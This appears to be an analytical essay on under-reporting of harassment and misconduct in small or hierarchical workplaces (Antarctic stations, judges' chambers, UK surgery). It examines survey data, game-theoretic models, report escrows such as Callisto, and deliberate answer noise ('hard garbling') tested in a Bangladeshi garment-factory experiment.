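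NSF's *Fact Sheet on USAP SAHCS Data* (2025) greatly overstates how many victims made an official report. It gives the share as 20.2 per cent, but the full results show that this is 19 of the 94 people who had told somebody about their most recent incident. Another 106 had told nobody, and 35 preferred not to answer, so the true share is 19 out of 235, or about 8 per cent. In ten further cases, the person the victim told made an official report, which raises the share to about 12 per cent. The share also depends on what counts as a report, since 38 people had told a supervisor, manager or commanding officer.

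Not knowing how to report cannot explain much of this silence, because 85 per cent of respondents knew how. The NSF asked people why they had not reported, and the answers differed between those who had told nobody and those who had confided in someone but made no official report.

| Reason | Told nobody (106 people) | Told someone, no official report (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It was not serious enough | 58% | 60% |
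| Decided to handle it alone | 39% | 32% |
| It would not be taken seriously | 30% | 37% |
| The person would not be punished | 24% | 47% |
| It happens all the time and nobody reports it | 21% | 27% |
| Fear of social retaliation | 12% | 35% |
| Fear of retaliation by the employer | 8% | 25% |
| Did not know whom to tell | 8% | 8% |

Fear of retaliation was about three times as common among people who had confided in someone as among those who had not. Their incidents may have been worse, or their colleagues may have warned them against reporting. Either way, many of them had thought about reporting and expected it to be dangerous or useless. Social retaliation worried them somewhat more than retaliation by their employer, though the difference was only six people. This makes sense at a station where they could not avoid anyone they upset.

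This survey cannot show whether the new measures increased reporting. The NSF calls it a baseline, and it covers seasons when some of the changes were still new.

There has been some reform at other field sites too. Karen Marrongelle of the NSF told Congress that, from January 2023, institutions proposing off-site research would have to certify that they had a plan for dealing with harassment there. Training may help people use such plans. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* compared field staff at a US state agency who took a 90-minute course with colleagues who did not. The course improved participants' knowledge and confidence and, to a lesser extent, their intention to act. But the Antarctic results suggest that knowledge alone will not produce many reports.

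### Law clerks and surgeons

A law clerk is usually a recent graduate who spends a year or two helping a judge research cases and draft opinions. US federal judges often have life tenure, and their recommendations can shape a clerk's career. The legal profession is large, so clerks have many possible employers, but law firms may ask the judge about a former clerk. A judge with two clerks can also easily guess which of them complained.

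The federal judiciary surveyed its employees in early 2023. U.S. Courts' *Workplace Conduct Working Group Report* (2025) on the survey concluded that misconduct appeared less common than in the other two branches of government, but that employees were reluctant to report it. According to JDJournal's *Workplace Misconduct in U.S. Courts*, 63 employees said a judge had harassed them and 174 described other abusive conduct by judges.

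The same article gives law clerks and other staff in judges' chambers the lowest rate of misconduct (4.6 per cent), less than half the rate in federal public defenders' offices (10.4 per cent). This suggests that a tiny office under one powerful person is not always the most dangerous place to work. Most judges may treat their clerks well, and clerks who stay only a year have less time to experience misconduct. But some clerks may also have feared that their answers would identify them.

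News accounts disagree about what judiciary employees said about reporting misconduct. JDJournal states that 42 per cent would feel comfortable reporting it. Condon and Sneed, in *Judiciary employee survey shows general job happiness*, write that fewer than half believed court workers were willing to report it. The difference matters because people can misjudge their colleagues' willingness to report. Neither figure measures how often employees actually report misconduct.

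In *Federal Judiciary Employees Lack Confidence in Internal Processes and Rarely Report Misconduct*, Shatzman lists employees' reasons for not reporting, which are familiar from other workplaces: they doubted that anything would be done, distrusted the process and feared retaliation. Fewer than 20 per cent of those who had used the internal procedures thought the investigation had been thorough and impartial. Shatzman campaigns on this issue, but staff at the federal courts in Washington, D.C., where judges are responsible for policing one another, said similar things in a separate confidential survey. One, quoted by NCJA, saw no point in reporting "because discipline is nonexistent".

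Clerks also lack some protections that other employees have. A column in Above the Law notes that Title VII does not cover the federal judiciary and that clerks rarely quit. OPB's *Judicial system fails at policing workplace misconduct, study finds* (2024) reports that employees who want a lawyer during the complaint process have to pay for one themselves. It also describes the investigation of a federal judge in Alaska, which apparently began with a tip rather than a clerk's formal complaint.

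GAO's *Federal Judiciary* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, lists national and regional measures the courts had already taken against misconduct. But the judiciary had not yet worked out how to measure whether they were effective, and was waiting for the survey results before doing so.

Surgeons in the UK are less isolated than field scientists. They also depend less on one person than law clerks do, because trainees usually work under several consultants (senior specialists). Their main difficulty is that the National Health Service provides nearly all surgical training, so a trainee who changes hospitals stays in the same health service and often in the same small speciality.

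Begeny, Arshad and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual harassment, sexual assault and rape by colleagues in the surgical workforce*, analysed answers from 1,434 surgical staff. In the previous five years, 63 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men had experienced sexual harassment by colleagues. About 11 per cent of the women had experienced forced physical contact linked to career opportunities, which suggests that some surgeons directly used their influence over careers to coerce colleagues.

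The study measured trust in the responsible bodies, not how often people reported. Only 15 per cent of women thought that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, dealt adequately with sexual misconduct, compared with 49 per cent of men. For the Royal Colleges, the surgeons' professional bodies, the figures were 31 and 60 per cent. These results are consistent with women staying silent because they expect little from a complaint, but do not prove it. There is more direct evidence on bullying and racism. *Interest in cardiothoracic surgery* cites surveys in which 67 per cent did not report bullying and 69 per cent did not report racism.

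People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, as in other voluntary surveys, so Begeny and colleagues encouraged people to take part whether or not they had seen misconduct. They also weighted part of the sample to match the surgical workforce in England, which raised the harassment figure for women to 71 per cent.

### Isolation, hierarchy and reform

| Field | Isolation | One powerful superior | Change to the system | What followed |
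|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field sites | High | Often, the lead scientist | Plans required for NSF-funded work from 2023 | No comparison over time |
| Antarctic stations | Very high | Usually not | Helpline, advocates, case tracking | Most know how to report, but about 8% did |
| Federal law clerks | Low, but in tiny offices | Yes, the judge | National and regional measures | Under 20% of users thought investigations thorough and impartial |
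| UK surgeons | Low | Several, over a career | A working party formed in 2022 to gather evidence | One survey, so no trend |

None of the studies behind this table separates the effect of a field's size from the effect of its hierarchy. Law clerks have the most powerful superiors but work in a large profession, while field scientists often work in a small speciality under a dominant lead scientist. A low reporting rate in either group could come from dependence on one person, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

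The evidence from Antarctica comes closest to separating the effects of a small community from those of hierarchy. A supervisor was responsible in only about 18 per cent of the most recent incidents, and the target's own supervisor in 6 per cent, so most people who stayed silent were not protecting themselves from their own boss. This suggests that living and working among the same few people can discourage reporting even without much hierarchy. But the largest group thought the incident was not serious enough, a reason people in a large company might also have given.

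It is also unclear whether people in small fields report less often. The Antarctic reporting rate of about 8 per cent is close to the rates for university staff and graduate students in the National Academies' report. Many academics also work in small specialities, so this comparison may hide a real effect. A better test would compare postdocs in large and small specialities at the same universities, with similar supervisors and the same complaints office. If those in small specialities reported equally serious harassment less often, the size of the speciality would be a likely reason.

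All four cases also mainly concern sexual harassment, bullying or other mistreatment of staff. Reporting of research misconduct could work differently. In a tiny speciality, the few people able to recognise invented data may also review the culprit's papers, so they could object without making a complaint. But they may be his co-authors or need his approval for their next grant.

### Can small groups deal with misconduct themselves?

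Small groups should have some advantages in dealing with misconduct. At a station where everybody eats in the same room, a harasser cannot easily hide what he does. He also needs the goodwill of the people around him, and a colleague he respects can tell him to stop long before anyone files a complaint. If this works, a low reporting rate may partly mean that people are solving problems informally.

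Misconduct in these fields is visible. In the Antarctic survey, 69 per cent of those who answered had seen at least one incident. Among surgeons, 90 per cent of women and 81 per cent of men had witnessed sexual harassment. Women surgeons were about twice as likely as men to have witnessed an assault, and *Seeing the unseen*, a later study by the same team, examines why colleagues perceive their workplace so differently. Some of the gap may exist because men and women worked in different hospitals, since the original survey did not compare them within the same one.

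There is much less evidence that visibility leads to correction. Of the 383 Antarctic witnesses who answered, 247 (about 64 per cent) had told nobody about the most recent incident they saw. The NSF's fact sheet mistakenly gives 64.5 per cent as the share who *had* talked to someone. When the person misbehaving was a supervisor, witnesses said the incident was one of several in 41 of 53 cases, compared with 138 of 349 when the person was not a supervisor. Informal pressure may therefore be weakest against people with authority, although supervisors may simply spend more time with the people they harass.

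Some informal help works. One Antarctic witness described groups of women interrupting a man at the bar when he approached someone who was drunk. An engineering professor interviewed for the National Academies met the other women in her department for coffee every month and found harassment easier to face with "a team behind you". Some women said they might have left their field without such support. Surveys can also miss successful interventions, because a man who stopped after someone spoke to him privately still counts as having harassed someone.

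But these efforts often protect people only for the moment. The man at the bar tried again on other evenings. At one research camp, the director believed a woman's account and told the man responsible to stay away from her, but he kept sitting beside her at the fire at night and trying to put his arm around her.

A small community can also know about someone's misconduct for years without removing him. One woman in Antarctica was exercising alone when a contractor came in, asked to watch and then invited her to his room. She had heard that people had reported him several times over multiple seasons, and that he "still gets rehired".

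## Waiting for someone else to report first

Several people may know that the same professor harasses students, and each may be willing to complain if others do too, but nobody will complain if they all wait for someone else to go first. A university can dismiss a single accuser as mistaken or malicious, and the professor's friends can retaliate against her. Five people with similar accounts are harder to discredit or punish.

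In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) give two reasons why reporting first is worse than reporting later. The first accuser often has only her word against his, and she cannot know whether anybody will back her up. She may also be unsure whether what happened was harassment. A student might wonder if a professor's lingering hug was just clumsy, and make up her mind only when she hears that he does it to others. But people may accuse those who report later of copying the first complaint, according to a post on the Women in Astronomy blog (2014).

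### A two-person example

Suppose a professor has harassed two doctoral students, Ana and Beth, who cannot discuss with each other what to do. A student who stays silent gets a payoff of 0. A student who reports alone gets −4, because the university will probably do nothing and the professor will retaliate. If both report, the university removes him and each student gets 3. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

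| | Beth reports | Beth stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports | 3, 3 | −4, 0 |
| Ana stays silent | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If Ana expects Beth to report, she should report too, since 3 is better than 0. If she expects Beth to stay silent, she should stay silent. Joint reporting and joint silence are both stable because neither student can do better by changing only her own decision. Both would prefer joint reporting, but that preference alone does not ensure that they report. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

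If q is the chance that Beth reports, Ana should report when

3q − 4(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Ana may not even know that Beth exists. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the professor has harassed anyone else, she should stay silent even if she is certain that any other target would report.

Cheng and Hsiaw (2020), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, try to work out which of the two outcomes to expect. In their model, many people work for one manager, and each knows only her own experience of him. A report is more likely to succeed if others report as well, and a failed report brings retaliation. Because people's private information differs slightly, nobody can be sure what the others will do. This uncertainty leaves the model with only one outcome, in which each person reports if her experience was worse than a certain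 threshold.

This method, known as global games, assumes that a person on the borderline between reporting and silence considers every level of participation by others equally likely. For Ana, that means a 50 per cent chance that Beth reports. Reporting is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so she stays silent. If the university reduced the loss from reporting alone from 4 to 2 by protecting students against retaliation, reporting would be worth 0.5 and both students would report, even though a student who reported alone would still lose 2.

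Cheng and Hsiaw's main result is that people under-report if and only if the manager's misconduct is widespread. They use "under-report" in a narrow sense, to mean that everyone would be better off if all of them were more willing to report. This excludes a lone target who stays silent because nobody could corroborate her account, so the result gives no reason to think that isolated misconduct gets reported.

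Misconduct can remain an open secret even when everyone in a department has had nearly the same bad experience, knows that the others have too, and knows that they would all gain by reporting together. Almost nobody reports, because each person still doubts that the others will. Private warnings do little to reduce this doubt. A newspaper article can do more, because each reader knows that the others have probably read it.

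The model also predicts that encouraging reports can make some people more reluctant to report. If the worst managers respond by refusing to mentor anyone, people mistreated by the remaining managers will think corroboration is less likely. However, Cheng and Hsiaw assume that each manager's tendency to misbehave is fixed, so the model leaves out managers who behave better because they fear complaints.

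### How an escrow works

An escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds a report unseen until a set condition is met, usually the arrival of a second report about the same person. Ayres and Unkovic propose one for sexual harassment at universities, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The target writes an account, guided by questions about dates and other evidence, and deposits it with an agent independent of the university.
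2. The agent checks her identity, for example through her university email address, and tells neither the university nor the accused about the deposit.
3. If someone else deposits an account about the same man, the agent checks that both seem genuine and describe similar enough conduct.
4. The agent sends both accounts to the university together, as a formal complaint.

The target could turn her deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time before a match. Ayres and Unkovic slightly favour barring her from withdrawing it for a year or two, which would stop people from making a deposit just to see whether it matched and then taking it back.

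Neither depositor knows whether she is the first, so it is hard to accuse the second of copying. If both describe the same unusual behaviour, their accounts support each other. Each account is also written soon after the events, even if the match comes years later.

The escrow changes Ana's decision because a deposit is still worth 3 if Beth makes one too, but 0 instead of −4 if Beth does not. Depositing is therefore never worse for Ana than staying silent. Joint silence remains stable, since Ana gains nothing from a deposit if Beth is certain not to make one, but any chance that Beth will deposit makes depositing the better choice for Ana.

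In practice, writing the account for a deposit takes time and causes distress. If Ana counts this as a loss of 0.5, she needs at least a 17 per cent chance that Beth will also deposit. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that an unmatched deposit will leak and bring the full loss of 4, the figure rises to about 26 per cent, which is still less than half of the 57 per cent she needs to report directly.

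A university can also run such a scheme itself, with an ombudsman who keeps reports sealed until there are enough of them. In the published version of their work, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) find that these "holding tanks" can encourage reporting but can also backfire. According to a summary by the Rotman School of Management, this is because people may again be unsure whether their report will lead to action. Hsiaw told Brandeis International Business School that a holding tank might deter people from reporting. This seems most likely where a single complaint would have had a fair chance. A student with incriminating emails may not need a second accuser, and making her wait for one leaves her worse off unless she can still complain directly.

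### Whether escrows lead to more investigations

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each harassing professor targets between one and four students. They chose the numbers after informally asking professors and students to guess. Without an escrow, 10 per cent of targets complain on their own initiative. With an escrow that opens after two deposits, 5 per cent of those who would have complained directly use it instead, as do 15 per cent of those who would have stayed silent.

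| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average harasser | 27.3% | 31.2% |

The improvement is modest, and about three-quarters of deposits are never matched. The average gain also depends on the assumption that nearly half of harassers target four students. If nearly half targeted only one and few targeted four, the gain would shrink from 3.9 percentage points to about 1.3.

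The result depends even more on how many people use the escrow instead of complaining directly. If 30 per cent did so, rather than 5 per cent, the university would investigate slightly fewer harassers than it would without an escrow. Requiring three deposits is also worse than having no escrow, because 97 per cent of deposits then go unmatched. If 70 per cent of targets would have complained anyway, the escrow reduces the chance of an investigation from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent.

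The simulation rests on guesses and leaves out false complaints, so it cannot predict what would happen at a real university. It does show that an escrow is most promising where few people complain directly and most offenders have several targets.

The best-known real system is Callisto, which lets students at US universities record a sexual assault and release the report only if someone else names the same person. According to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018), 13 universities with over 100,000 students had adopted it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto website were five times as likely to report the assault as other survivors, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Arun and colleagues regard these results as a very strong case for such escrows.

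The figures do not show that Callisto caused anyone to report, because students chose whether to visit the website, and those already thinking of reporting had the most reason to visit. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 survivors are seriously considering a report, and that 160 of them visit the website, compared with 40 of the other 800. Suppose also that the website has no effect, and that 25 per cent of those considering a report make one, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. About 20.6 per cent of visitors will then report, compared with 4.1 per cent of non-visitors, which is a fivefold difference.

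The evidence for a shorter delay has similar problems. Callisto may have attracted people who would have reported quickly anyway, and a new system has had little time to collect reports from people who wait for years. The figures also don't separate the effect of matching from the effect of having a clear website for complaints. A better test would introduce Callisto at randomly chosen universities first, then survey students both there and at the universities still without it. The figure of 100,000 students counts everyone enrolled at the 13 universities, most of whom probably never needed the system.

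### Who holds the reports and who decides

An escrow works only if people trust whoever runs it. A student who wants to accuse a dean may fear that the dean can pressure an ombudsman or get into the files. Even if she trusts the ombudsman, another of the dean's targets may not, and so won't file the report that would match hers.

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow in which several independent organisations would each hold a share of every report, so that no single holder has to be trusted. The organisations would use cryptography to compare reports without reading them, and a dishonest minority of them would not learn what a report contains or who made it. When enough reports match, the system reveals them and the reporters' names to an authority that can act.

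People would register in advance, ideally when they joined the university, so that registering would not suggest they had something to report. The organisations would also add dummy reports at random times to hide the real ones. Arun and colleagues proved that the design is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions and built a working prototype. The proof is of little use if one person can put pressure on most of the organisations, which might happen in a small field.

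Each person would also choose how many matching reports there must be before hers can be released. Suppose three people accuse the same man and choose thresholds of two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because the third person wants at least five reports. If a fourth person then chooses three, the system releases every report except the one with a threshold of five. Arun and colleagues think that two is suitable for many cases of sexual misconduct, but that someone accusing a government might want 50 or more. Ayres and Unkovic considered letting people choose but preferred a fixed threshold, because they expected choice to lead to fewer investigations overall.

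An alternative proposal, for early-career scientists who suspect a senior colleague of fabricating or falsifying data, relies on one trusted official and leaves the reporters in control throughout. It has four stages:

- **Submission:** The scientist describes what she saw to a research integrity official, who explains her options. If she decides to drop the matter, the official erases the record.
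- **Monitoring:** The official looks for several reports about the same person or laboratory. If there are any, he tells each reporter that others exist, but not who they are or what they reported.
- **Coordination:** He asks what each reporter is willing to share with the others. This can range from nothing to a joint meeting.
- **Action:** Those who want to go ahead make a formal report, alone or together.

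Ana and Beth would learn that they were not alone before either had to commit to reporting. But either could still back out, so they might both stay silent. Ayres and Unkovic rejected a similar design for harassment complaints because automatic forwarding assures each depositor that the other's complaint will also go ahead. They also worried that people would make false deposits to learn who else had complained.

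Sharing information has another drawback. Witnesses who compare notes no longer give independent evidence, so the official would record what each had learned from the others. The scheme also needs an official with enough scientific judgement to tell fraud from an honest mistake, and its designers suggest retired researchers. It does have an advantage in cases of research misconduct, because a doctoral student may be unsure whether her supervisor is dishonest or careless, and the official can help her find out before anyone makes an accusation.

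### When a reporter needs her colleagues' support

Sometimes, after one person reports misconduct, a colleague who could corroborate the report must decide whether to speak up. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this situation in the UK's National Health Service. Once a doctor or nurse reports a problem, colleagues can support her, desert her by staying silent, or build a case against her. Hospital managers then decide whether to accept the report, based partly on how many colleagues support it.

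Colleagues who give evidence may draw attention to their own conduct. A nurse who confirms that a ward was unsafe may have to explain why she kept working there. Ercole assumes that each colleague has a slightly different impression of how serious the problem is. Leaving aside those who work against the reporter, colleagues support her if the seriousness exceeds

(k + h + g × s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ B

where k is the effort of giving evidence and h is the harm from having one's own conduct examined. The share of colleagues whose support the managers require is s, and g is how much better off a colleague is for having deserted if the managers reject the report. B is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for having supported a report that the managers accept.

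With invented values of k = 1, h = 2, g = 2, s = 0.5 and B = 1, colleagues support a report only if the problem's seriousness is above 5. An amnesty for witnesses, which Ercole recommends, would remove h and lower this threshold to 3. If managers instead demanded support from three-quarters of colleagues, the threshold would rise to 9.

The formula does not include the punishment that the reporter herself faces. Ercole concludes that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers accept. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that colleagues' own rewards and risks do not depend on what happens to her. In reality, a law that also protected witnesses would make supporting her less risky.

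Heese and Perez-Cavazos's study of safety complaints suggests otherwise, since inspectors found more violations when losing a job became less costly. But inspectors may not need support from the reporter's colleagues, and in Ercole's model managers can also accept the most serious reports without it. Protecting the reporter probably helps more when an outsider can verify the facts, such as when a dataset contains impossible values. It may help less when the case depends on co-authors who would have to explain why they put their names on the same paper.

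Ercole acknowledges that the model treats hospital management as one person and colleagues as largely alike, and that it leaves out loyalty and self-deception. Ercole supports the theory with examples from public inquiries but does not test whether an amnesty would work.

Colleagues might be more willing to speak up if they could all do so at once. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a public letter whose signatures stay secret until enough people have signed. For example, the organisers could publish all the names together once 200 professors sign, and destroy the list if too few do. Witnesses can sign too, so the letter, unlike a harassment escrow, can work when only one person was targeted.

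The model mainly assumes that a committed group signs regardless of what others do, that each signer is safer in a larger group, and that people trust whoever holds the list. Cashman finds that secrecy brings in more people when the danger it removes outweighs the trouble of signing. In one numerical example, conditions for speaking out range from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (very favourable). People join an open letter once conditions pass 0.643 and the conditional letter once they pass 0.618, so the conditional letter has a small advantage.

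It disappears if a larger group offers no extra protection or if the committed group is already big enough to trigger publication. If the organisers publish failed lists, signers face the same danger as in an open letter and gain nothing for the extra trouble. The model also needs the committed group because it assumes that each of the other signers is too small a share of the total to trigger publication alone. That assumption suits a letter with 200 signatures better than an escrow that opens at two, where one more person can be enough to open it. In a university, the committed group might be professors close to retirement or people who have already complained publicly.

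### Delay, single targets and false matches

Delay is the most serious objection to escrows. A student who would have complained today may make a deposit instead, and the professor may harass others while she waits for a match. She can turn her deposit into a direct complaint, but this helps only if she does it. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that the agent remind depositors when the legal deadline for a claim is approaching, but by then several years may have passed.

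An escrow also does nothing about an offender whose only target uses it. Ayres and Unkovic cite a study of 92 harassers in labour arbitration cases, who averaged 2.3 targets each. This is weak evidence that most harassers have several targets, because a few men with many targets can raise the average and cases with several accusers may be more likely to reach arbitration. Universities might also take single complaints less seriously once they got used to receiving them in pairs, and harassers would then be safe until a second person complained.

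Matching makes some false accusations less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a professor has 20 students and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a false accusation. The chance of at least one false accusation is about 18 per cent, but the chance of two or more is under 2 per cent. Matching does not protect against two students with a grudge who agree on a story. Investigators can look for signs of collusion, which is less likely between accusers who studied in different years and live in different cities.

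An offender might also accuse himself under a false name, or have a friend accuse him, to find out whether anyone has reported him. Arun and colleagues consider every escrow vulnerable to this. Their design ties each report to a verified identity, which the authority learns if there is a match. That should deter someone who fears the consequences of a false report, but not a friend willing to take the blame.

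Deciding what counts as a match can be difficult too. One student may say that a professor demanded sex in return for a grade, while another says that he told crude jokes in lectures. If the agent forwards both reports, the first student is the only person making the serious accusation, which is what she used the escrow to avoid. If the agent waits for a closer match, the professor can threaten other students in the meantime.

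The accused may also have trouble defending himself against a detailed account that is several years old. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people deposit their own version of an incident they think could lead to a complaint. This would help a professor who remembers an awkward conversation, but not one whose accuser has invented the whole event.

In a small field, an escrow shared by several institutions could connect reports that no single university would see together. A man who harassed one student at each of three universities would have three potential accusers in the same system, even if he had moved each time before anyone complained. But he would probably recognise all three from their accounts, and he might still be reviewing their grant applications when the investigation began.

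## Anonymous reports and deliberate noise

Even if a complaints office keeps a student's name out of everything it sends to her professor, he may recognise her from the events she describes. People often confuse three kinds of protection. A report is anonymous if nobody knows who made it, as with an unsigned letter. It is confidential if the recipient knows who made it and keeps the name secret. It is deniable if no record proves that a particular person reported anything, so that person can plausibly deny it.

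An arrangement can offer one of these without the others. An unsigned letter is nominally anonymous, but if only one person could have written it, she cannot plausibly deny doing so. A telephone survey can give respondents deniability even though the interviewer hears every answer and the employer knows whom the interviewer called.

### Why leaving out the name is not enough

In a small laboratory, the details that make an anonymous report usable can also identify its author. Suppose a professor has three doctoral students, and one of them writes an unsigned letter to the dean saying that he put his hand on her leg in a taxi after a conference dinner in March. Only she was in the taxi with him, so he knows who wrote the letter. If she leaves out the taxi, the dinner and the month, the dean learns only that a professor has touched a student, which is too vague to investigate. A complaint about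 a joke in a lecture to 300 students is much safer, because anyone in the room could have made it.

An investigation can give the reporter away even if nobody outside the complaints office reads her report. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an employee who tells an outside auditor about a problem known to only a few colleagues. If the auditor arrives soon afterwards, her employer can guess that one of them talked. European law requires confidential reporting channels, but it gives no formal guarantee about what an organisation can infer from what the auditor does next. Richter and Kusner are particularly concerned with AI developers because their employees are likely to notice many risks before outsiders do.

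They propose a measurable standard of deniability. When a company tries to work out from the list of audits whether a particular report exists, its probability of concluding "yes" may be at most δ higher if the report exists than if it doesn't, where δ is a small number. If δ is 0.1 and the company starts from even odds, it will guess correctly at most 55 per cent of the time.

Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious way to meet this standard, sometimes ignoring the reports and auditing a company at random, achieves very little. With ten companies, an auditor who always chooses at random misses the one with the most reports 90 per cent of the time. An auditor who mixes reports with random choices has to choose at random about 89 per cent of the time to keep δ at 0.1, and still misses that company at least 80 per cent of the time.

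Their method adds noise to a running count of reports about each company, and the auditor uses the noisy counts to choose which companies to audit. The noise needed grows very slowly with the number of audits, so a company with far more reports than the others will usually stand out. In simulations, this worked much better than choosing companies at random. But a laboratory or small charity with only one report will not stand out. The privacy guarantee covers a single report, and weakens in proportion to the number of reports the same person files. It also does not cover the questions the auditor asks after arriving, which may reveal more than the visit did.

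### How hard garbling works

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an organisation that relies on a potential whistleblower to learn about misconduct, while the person responsible can threaten to retaliate if the organisation acts. If a university investigates professors only after complaints, any investigation reveals that somebody complained. A professor can then threaten to ruin his student's career if an investigation begins, and he never has to carry out the threat as long as she stays silent. If the university sometimes investigates professors nobody has complained about, an investigation is weaker evidence that she complained. The university therefore has to weaken the link between complaints and its actions, even though this makes its actions less accurate.

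Hard garbling adds deliberate noise to the answers to yes-or-no questions. A computer records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. An older technique, proposed by Stanley Warner in 1965, leaves the randomising to the respondents. They might roll a die and say "yes" on a one or a two, even if the true answer is "no". Many people ignore the die and say "no" because it is safer. If everyone whose true answer is "no" does this, any "yes" must be true, and the protection disappears. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the computer records some "yes" answers even if everybody says "no".

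Suppose that 1,000 people answer a question about harassment and that 50 of them (5 per cent) truthfully say "yes". The computer changes 20 per cent of the other 950 answers, which adds 190 automatic complaints. The records now contain 240 complaints, or 24 per cent. Because the organisation knows the share of answers changed, it can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − share changed) ÷ (1 − share changed)

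= (0.24 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05

Only 50 of the 240 recorded complaints, about 21 per cent, are real. If the list leaked, everyone on it could say the computer had put them there, which would be true for about four in five of them.

Garbling also makes silence less safe. Someone who answers "no" still has a 20 per cent chance of appearing on the list, so she gains less by hiding the truth. That encourages reporting, but it may harm people who never wanted to be linked to a complaint.

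The figure of 21 per cent assumes that whoever reads the list has no other information. A harasser usually has some, because he knows whom he has harassed. If he already thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular student would say "yes", seeing a "yes" beside her name raises it to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent. Noise that works well in a factory could therefore give very little protection to a student in a three-person laboratory.

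Small groups are also hard to measure. In the example with 1,000 people, if the computer treats each answer independently, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. In a department of 20 people with the same true rate, it moves the estimate by about 11 points, more than twice that rate.

An organisation can cut this error from 1.5 points to about 0.3 in the larger group by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance. But this weakens the protection. A supervisor who knows that exactly two of ten answers are automatic and sees three complaints can work out that at least one person complained.

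### The experiment with garment workers

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). They worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that wanted to know how its managers, more than 90 per cent of them men, treated workers. In an earlier survey of the country's garment workers, 20 per cent said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1 per cent said they had experienced it. A gap this wide suggests that targets were keeping quiet, even though one incident can have many witnesses.

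Interviewers telephoned workers from two factories outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them, 63 per cent of those they tried to recruit. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type, the interviewer read out examples and asked for a single "yes" or "no". The analysis covers only 2,143 of them, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for recording answers.

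Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling, which changed 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes". They also randomly varied whether interviewers spent extra time building rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, and whether they asked which team or supervisor the worker had.

| Type of harassment | Direct question | Hard garbling, automatic answers removed | Estimated effect of garbling |
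|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | +4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% | +4.4 points |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% | +4.8 points |

Garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, of sexual harassment by 271 per cent and of threats by 45 per cent. Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) repeat these figures in a conference abstract on the same experiment. They measure the increases against a control group who answered the direct question without extra rapport and with their team on record. In that group, 1.5 per cent reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threats.

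The control group had about 400 members, so the two large percentages correspond to about six and seven people. Among everyone who answered directly, the reported rates of physical and sexual harassment were slightly higher, and garbling roughly tripled those rates.

The increase in percentage points is a better guide, though it is uncertain too. In slides on the experiment, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) use the method for calculating errors that they had registered in advance, which gives a plausible range of about 1 to 8.6 points for the increase in reports of sexual harassment. The 2023 paper gives a narrower range because its method accounts for the fixed number of automatic answers in each batch. Under both methods, it is unlikely that garbling had no effect.

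Building rapport and not recording respondents' teams had no clear effect on reports of any of the three types of harassment. Rapport may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Not recording teams may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment, but it also prevented the company from learning how many teams had a problem.

Garbling raised men's reports of threats by about 12 points and women's by less than 3. For physical and sexual harassment, the difference between men and women could be due to chance.

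A more serious doubt is that reassuring language, rather than garbling itself, may account for some of the increase in reports. Interviewers told the garbling group that it was "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were "fully protected", but the script for the direct question did not include these assurances. To check whether this mattered, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone directly about another sensitive matter, supervisors obstructing requests for leave. The two groups answered similarly, which suggests that the garbling group had not simply become more trusting in general. Confusion about the procedure does not explain the result either. When the researchers treated everyone who had misunderstood it as having answered "no", garbling still increased reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

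Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, report finding the same effect in a community survey and a pilot study. They also describe a larger experiment with 5,377 workers, planned for the winter of 2025–26, which gives both groups assurances as similar as possible and compares changing 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes" with changing 1 per cent. If 1 per cent encourages people just as much, an employer could have far more accurate records. In the example with 1,000 people, about 84 per cent of recorded complaints would be real instead of 21 per cent. To find out whether garbling produces false complaints, the interviewers also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, and the researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports.

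### What the answers imply about reporting rates

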